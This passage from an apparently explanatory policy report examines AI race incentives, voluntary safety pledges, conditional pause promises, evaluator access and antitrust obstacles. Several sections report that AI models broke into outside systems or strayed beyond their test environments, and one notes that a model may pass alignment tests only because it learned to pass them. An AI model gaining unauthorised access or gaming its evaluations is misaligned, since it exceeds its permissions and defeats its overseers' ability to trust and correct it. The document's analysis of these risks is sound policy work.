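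More recently, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) concluded in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower existential risk. The risk may fall when there are few firms, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, because each can then spend on safety as well as speed.

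All of these are discounts on compute that a developer may use as it likes. A true safety subsidy would depend on how the developer uses the compute. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes price changes alone as unpromising and suggests a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. Such a discount would lower the alignment tax directly, but the audit would require much of the same verification as a binding rule.

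### People in a race game

The models assume that developers calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance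 of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, and 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

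The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This was the clearest pattern, though it came from analyses the researchers had not planned. Participants who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose Unsafe, as the paper's title says, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect applied when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for each participant's first move.

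The game also differs from the races in the models. Its setbacks affected only the winner, so players could not harm a rival or the public by being careless. And in the group where the maximum risk was 10%, racing was better for both players, because two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe.

### Language models in the same game

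Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average of 56% was close to GPT-5.4-nano's, but the similarity means little because people varied far more than most of the models. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, humans appeared in every one, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

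The wording of the instructions could affect choices more than anything in the game. Describing the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also ran games with three to five players, using the two small OpenAI models. Unsafe choices did not increase steadily with the number of players.

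A plausible choice does not prove that a model understood the game. When the researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better, but their choices would still depend on how someone described the company to them.

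Games like this can show whether an incentive is enough to make players copy a rival's shortcuts. It apparently can be for human players, which gives a regulator a reason to deal with the first visible breach quickly. The games cannot show how often a company would skip a safety check, because a participant decides alone within two minutes for a couple of pounds, while a developer has lawyers, investors, a reputation and staff who may object. The experiments also had no regulator and no way for players to make binding agreements. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to the game, which would test a common rule more directly.

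## Voluntary pledges by AI companies

No regulator fines a company for breaking an ordinary voluntary pledge, so the penalty has to come from people who object to the breach. Staff may leave, recruits may go elsewhere, customers may switch suppliers, and politicians may pass the law the company had hoped to avoid.

These reactions take the place of the fine in the two-firm example. At a 10% risk of disaster, and with outsiders noticing half of all breaches, the loss of staff, customers and goodwill would have to exceed half of what a firm expects to earn by skipping safety work to deter a breach. Fear of embarrassment may well make a company publish a test report, since doing so loses it little business. It is much less likely to make a company accept a delay that lets rivals take the lead.

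Investors can be forgiving of safety lapses. On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so the company did see some need to reassure people.

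The threat of regulation depends on the government. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments treated them as a stopgap, intending to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later the threat was weaker. When the White House announced a new accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

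Existing law can also make a pledge partly enforceable. American companies are not allowed to mislead their customers or investors, so a company that falsely says it runs a safety test could face legal action for deception, but a vague promise is much harder to prove false.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that reputation can raise standards across the industry, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. For this to work, a company only has to show that a practice is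 possible and put companies without it at a disadvantage, and it doesn't have to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition also lowers standards. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that a leader pushing ahead speeds up the whole field.

Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice spreading in this way. In these documents, a company describes which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. No law required any of this, but a framework takes little work to write, so its spread doesn't show that companies will copy a precaution that delays them by months.

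Some companies appear to have accepted a larger tax. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error, to improve safety. But they did so after their models had broken into outsiders' systems, so they also had legal and commercial reasons to be careful. Anthropic later delayed a training run as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture inadequate but still credits it with some decisions made at substantial cost.

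Amodei does not think the race to the top is enough, and in the same essay he proposed legislation on risk assessments, audits and the pace of development. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and called on governments to require the other companies to do the same.

### Four pledges

Governments have brokered four main pledges since 2023:

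| Pledge | Companies | Main promise | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report on them publicly | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and stop if risks become intolerable | None required |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | An external auditor or evaluator |
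| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10, with 6 countries | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | Left partly to the companies |

In 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing by internal and outside experts, security for unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), and public reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. Most applied only to models more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and appointed nobody to monitor the companies.

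The Seoul commitments were the strictest of these pledges as written. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that point. A company that kept this promise strictly could face an alignment tax of any size, up to the loss of the whole product. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu signed, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not.

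The companies were to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. In March, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. One was a draft from xAI, which promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline in May and published it in August. Critics drew attention to the delay, but xAI faced no other penalty.

**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed this on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

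1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

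The first layer responds to failures at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had all admitted that some of their models had strayed outside their test environments. The six signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility that governments might later turn the measures into law.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), so they could comply with much of the accord at no extra cost. The accord also lets them decide how fast to develop AI, so Gan concluded that it would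 not slow the race.

External audits could still help, because a company's own staff may overlook or play down a failure. But the auditor reports to the board committee. If the directors keep a bad report to themselves, staff, customers and politicians cannot react to it, and their reaction is the only penalty for breaking the pledge.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security** on 9 November, as did countries including France and Canada. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so some of the signatories' main competitors remain outside the pact.

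### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, giving credit for conduct that companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, each scored at least 60%.

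Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of the promised security, though the company may have had it. Companies have a fair reason to keep some security measures secret, but outsiders then cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so neither company's conduct affects its reputation. Wang and colleagues identified this as a design flaw in the commitments, along with wording so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do.

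The scores also don't show how much the pledge changed companies' conduct. OpenAI might have published most of the same reports without it, and large developers have more staff to write them. Measuring the effect would require comparing each company's conduct before and after it signed, or comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

Companies do worse when assessors judge the content of their promises. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%.

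The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades conduct more broadly. For its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The grades depend heavily on the panel's judgement, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Still, the companies rank in a similar order in the other studies, with the developers that talk most about safety ahead of the rest.

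OpenAI could score 83% for keeping its 2023 promises but a C+ for safety because many of those promises were easy to keep. Even when companies mostly keep a weak pledge, it sustains only a small alignment tax.

### Late and missing safety reports

Safety reports are a useful test of whether the risk of damage to their reputation makes companies keep their pledges, since anyone can see whether a company has published a report. In 2025, companies still released several important models without one.

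Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Google said the earlier release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on the company's own label for its product. The label does not change the risk, and hundreds of thousands of people can use a model labelled "experimental".

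xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public, and xAI published a report in August. The criticism may have helped, although xAI might have published anyway. If it did help, it brought about a cheap document several weeks after people had begun using the model. The purpose of testing before release is to find dangers while the company can still hold the model back.

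### Clauses that let companies lower their safeguards

A company can weaken a voluntary pledge without breaking it by revising its terms. OpenAI allowed for this in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

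OpenAI reasons that its own restraint prevents less harm once a rival has released a dangerous system. This is sometimes true. If criminals can already get detailed help with a cyberattack from one model, making another model refuse the same help protects few people. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a second misaligned system can cause a disaster whether or not the first does.

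The conditions also leave most of the decision to OpenAI, which would be judging the rival's safeguards while losing business to it. The promise to remain safer than the rival sets a low minimum if the rival has almost no safeguards. The requirement to announce any change is more useful, since it at least lets other people see when OpenAI lowers its standard.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It has since loosened the policy. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

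Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the unconditional pledge to pause from the third version of the policy. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do. It has replaced some fixed requirements with published safety goals and regular risk reports, which are reviewed externally in some cases. Any remaining commitment to pause depends partly on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

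Gan's model only partly supports that reason. If one developer alone almost stops capability research, it reduces the danger but gives up nearly all of its chance of winning the commercial prize. Few companies would accept that loss to keep a promise they are free to rewrite.

The pause pledge barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the capabilities that would have triggered a pause. It would have become a serious constraint only as those capabilities approached, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. Any pledge with a distant trigger has this weakness, because a company can enjoy the good reputation for years and reconsider when the pledge starts to constrain it. Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders have no way to check what the company believes.

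### What outside reviewers can check

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed the part about misaligned models in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

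METR saw an internal version of Anthropic's report, and examples missing from the public version led it to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, the reviewers relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether it had left anything out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, though it did neither.

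A reviewer with access to raw records can find more, and so can a company that has to prepare those records for review. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and disclosed three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, it noticed transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had apparently tried to find every case the first time, so even an honest company can misreport its own conduct.

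METR had much greater access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could tell the public less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a rival that learns how to build better models may race harder, but without the evidence everyone else has to trust METR's judgement.

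METR also disagreed with Anthropic about Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had recently updated its threshold for automated AI research. The company writes the threshold, can change it, and is the first to judge whether its models have reached it. METR can dispute that judgement publicly but cannot overrule it.

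Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would have similar access, but a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order changes and punish the bank. An evaluator that depends on a company's consent can only publish its findings, within limits the company has agreed to.

Better access would not resolve every dispute either. Cotra pointed out that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to prove true or false, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned during training to pass such tests. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, kept a model out of use for three months, or spent a given share of its compute on safety research. It is much harder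 to verify that the model is safe afterwards, so a pledge to spend a fixed amount of time or compute is easier to enforce than a pledge to reach a level of safety.

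## Promises to slow down if rivals do too

A developer can make a pledge less risky by promising to slow down or pause only if named rivals do the same. This conditional commitment protects the company from bearing a large alignment tax alone. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as wanting this protection.

### How an assurance contract works

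Economists call a set of matching conditional promises an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use a simple one, charging backers only if enough people pledge to reach the project's target. A contract between AI developers would need four parts:

1. **Named parties.** The contract lists the companies that must sign before it binds any of them.
2. **A trigger.** A defined event starts the pause, such as an outside evaluator's report that a model can complete a particular set of AI research tasks unaided.
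3. **A check.** Someone whom all the parties trust confirms that each company has stopped, and goes on checking.
4. **A release.** If one company defects, the others may resume immediately.

Suppose that companies A, B and C are level with each other, and that the contract would stop each from training more capable models for three months. In this invented example, their expected earnings, after allowing for the chance of a disaster, are:

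| Companies that pause | Earnings of each that pauses | Earnings of each that races |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| One | 30 | 60 |
| Two | 40 | 75 |
| All three | 80 | – |

A company that pauses alone gets a payoff of 30, so no company wants to go first. Signing a contract to pause that takes effect only if all three companies sign is safe, because each company gets 80 if they all sign and still gets 50 if any of them refuses.

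Suppose C refuses to sign, perhaps because its managers think the danger is small. A and B could rewrite the contract to cover only themselves, but then they would get 40 each, less than the 50 they get by racing, so one refusal is enough to keep all three racing. If C were a year behind, A and B could safely ignore it for three months, so the contract needs to cover only the companies close enough to catch up during the pause.

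An ambiguous trigger can do as much damage. Say all three have signed, but the pause begins when AI "can automate AI research". A's managers think their newest model can. B and C might answer that a model needing human supervision doesn't count. If A stops, it gets 80 if the others stop too and 30 if neither does. If A carries on, it gets 75 in the first case and 50 in the second. Stopping is better only if A is at least 80% sure that the others will read the trigger its way. B and C face the same calculation, so all three may keep racing even if each privately thinks the trigger has been met.

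Vague wording does much less harm if companies can quickly check whether their rivals have stopped. If A could learn within days that its rivals had not stopped, and then resume and earn 48 instead of 30, it would need to be only about 29% sure that they would stop before stopping itself.

The example assumes that a company earns less by racing alone (75) than by slowing down with the other two (80), so none gains by cheating. If racing alone earned 90, each company would sign the agreement and then break it, unless it expected its rivals to notice and start racing again. A court order to keep the contract would solve that problem, but the contract might break antitrust law, and American courts do not enforce contracts that do.

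### What companies have promised

OpenAI made an early conditional commitment in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

This "stop and assist" clause would end a race by removing OpenAI from it, and it requires nothing of the project that is ahead. But the clause doesn't specify which rivals qualify or who judges, so OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values and how likely that project is to succeed. Anthropic might now fit the description, yet the two companies still compete, and an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

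In a more recent promise, quoted by Lawfare, a market-leading developer says it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The promise requires verification but doesn't specify which companies are near the frontier or what evidence would count, and "expect" commits the developer to less than "will" would.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier developers asked for tools to pace AI. It now has 1,386 signatures but contains no promise. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a reason signing might still help. He wanted to establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate, and hoped they would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Common knowledge matters in the three-company example because A has to judge what B and C think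 before it can safely stop. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said such measures would work only if they were international.

On 12 September, Amodei published a plan in three steps. Each depends on a larger group than the one before:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits outside evaluators, as Amodei committed Anthropic to doing on its own.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
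- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan sensibly puts verification in place before companies promise to slow down, because a company can't safely rely on a rival's pause until someone can confirm it. Amodei thought that delaying critical capabilities by even one or two years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, but he did not propose to halt training.

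*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other three leading companies replied the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

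Their conditions differed more than the headlines suggested:

| Leader | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Admit embedded evaluators | None |
| Amodei | Limit the pace of development | Other developers in democracies take part, and the delay does not exceed the US lead over China |
| Amodei | Pause development | A verifiable global freeze that includes China |
| Altman | Admit embedded evaluators | None stated |
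| Altman | Pace development | None stated, and no amount given |
| Musk | Endorsed Amodei's essay | No action specified |
| Hassabis | Endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay | Details to be settled; in January, he said he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused |

The entry on a pause comes from *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, December 2026). A week before it was published, Amodei had called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are compatible if Amodei considers a verified freeze that includes China desirable but very unlikely.

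Amodei argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. A pact among American companies could therefore sustain an alignment tax of months at most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the US would probably need an agreement with China.

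None of the September statements was an assurance contract, since nobody set a trigger, a date or a rule for release. But they showed that each company would publicly support a slower pace if the others did, which no company could have been sure of a day earlier.

### Whether a careful company should stop first

In autumn 2026, the writer Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed about whether a company that thinks AI is dangerous should wait for its rivals before slowing down.

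Alexander's essay *Against SURA* opposes a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their worried employees, including those who work on alignment, should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing.

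Alexander would prefer a pause by everyone, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from Plan C, in which careful companies are ahead when AI becomes dangerous. In Vitalik Buterin's account of the plan, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), careful companies widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superhuman, when extra time for alignment does the most good. They use the lead to absorb the alignment tax, putting all their effort into aligning one system and releasing it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

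A careful company that stops today loses that lead. If its alignment researchers resign, people who care less about the work replace them. Alexander therefore sees SURA as sacrificing the fallback for an unlikely first choice, and thinks it may even make Plan A less likely. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) adds that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. He also argues that if the leaders paused, the companies catching up would take more risks.

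Conditional promises also look easier to obtain than unilateral ones. Any company willing to stop alone should be willing to stop if its rivals do, and so should some companies that would never stop alone. In the three-company example, the promise yields 80 or 50, never 30.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and invites other companies and countries to help strengthen it. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the developer resumes training.

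Irving also disputed that conditional promises are always easier to get. A company that makes one agrees to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do. A board will find it much easier to decide to stop training on a set date than to decide that two competitors have probably crossed a disputed threshold and will probably stop if the company stops.

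The example supports Irving when checks are slow, because A would then have to be 80% sure of its rivals. A company that has visibly stopped also gives its rivals something definite to respond to. But under Irving's plan, the company still has to make the difficult judgement later of whether its rivals have really joined or are only saying so, and it loses part of its lead while it finds out. A company several months ahead could more easily try this than one that is level with a competitor.

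Axios reported Altman as saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. This is a small precedent for a company stopping alone, but OpenAI was dealing with a security failure and was not trying to persuade anyone else to stop.

A company that holds back may reduce the danger even if nobody follows. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieved just over a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. But that developer held back throughout the takeoff period, so a trial pause of a few weeks would achieve much less.

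Other critics accepted part of Alexander's case. Mowshowitz considers the need to prepare for Plan C its strongest point, but expects moderate forms of unilateral stopping to help both plans. Buterin objects that every developer that believes it is the responsible one can use the same argument to race. Alexander replied that his first choice is a pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, which he accepted they might fail to arrange (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Plan C thus also relies on a conditional pact, and a careless company only a month behind could ruin it by not signing.

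Lifland proposes a pause similar to Irving's for the whole United States. The US would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

### Why antitrust law makes joint promises risky

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including those that simply fix prices or limit output, without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most other cooperation by its effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". An agreement to slow AI development resembles a limit on output, because customers would get weaker models than they would have if the companies had kept competing.

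Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging poor work. One respondent to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of antitrust experts, cited that case as a reason to doubt that courts may weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

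The September statements led four paying AI subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

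The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives expressing similar opinions on the same day may not be enough. If the plaintiffs win, they can generally recover three times their losses. Antitrust law can therefore penalise companies for keeping a joint promise to slow down, even though such promises need enforcement. A unilateral pause like Irving's carries less antitrust risk, although a public offer to stop if particular rivals stop could look like an invitation to collude.

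Companies run less antitrust risk when cooperation leaves each free to set its own pace. They can share test methods and incident reports, test models jointly, or develop technical standards through an independent body. Exchanging training schedules or release dates would be much harder to defend. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

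The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. Courts must apply the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose. Congress wrote the law for companies that do research together, so it probably wouldn't protect an agreement to do less research.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect their position from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

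Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Many would welcome guidance instead. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the company's plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. Such guidance would make companies more confident about joint testing. But subscribers could still sue, so companies could hardly rely on it for a pause that leaves customers worse off.

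One respondent preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to prevent these risks themselves. Regulation would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal limit on how fast they develop AI don't need to agree on one with each other.

### What followed the September statements

Investors took the statements seriously enough to sell AI shares the following Monday. Sacks, the Trump adviser, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies. Later that month, the companies signed the White House Accord, which let each of them decide its own pace of development.

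By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei had also moved from coordination between companies towards legislation, proposing speed limits and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build better ones. Anthropic took several initial measures on its own, including a short waiting period. The second step of the September plan, common limits among the companies, remained a proposal.

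Distrust of the companies is one obstacle. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, pointed out that Anthropic was warning of disaster while preparing to raise about $100 billion from investors, and that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Olson's examples come mainly from investors, executives and officials, some of whom would lose business under stricter rules, so they are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

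A company can want a safer pace and also profit from it, so its motives don't show whether a pact would reduce the danger. Distrust of the evaluators is a more serious problem. Olson reported that sceptics object to METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. If a rival thinks the evaluator favours Anthropic, it won't trust a report that Anthropic has stopped, and the pact will have no accepted way to verify compliance. Several people with Washington connections told Axios that they were considering starting their own evaluation organisations.

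## Licensing and other binding law

A law can bind companies that would never sign a pact, and companies that obey it don't need an antitrust exemption. The alignment tax it can sustain depends on how it makes developers pay. Legislators have four main designs to choose from:

- Disclosure duties require a developer to publish its safety plans and report accidents. This costs little unless customers or politicians react to what they read.
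- Mandatory audits add an outside check on whether the developer did what it said. The developer pays for the audit and for fixing what the auditor finds.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm afterwards, which gives it a reason to take precautions beforehand. In Gan's model, even a perfect liability law left a 33% probability of catastrophe, because companies still raced for commercial leadership.
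- Licensing requires a regulator's approval before a developer trains or releases a model. The developer pays mainly by waiting, and loses the product if the regulator refuses.

### How a licence would work

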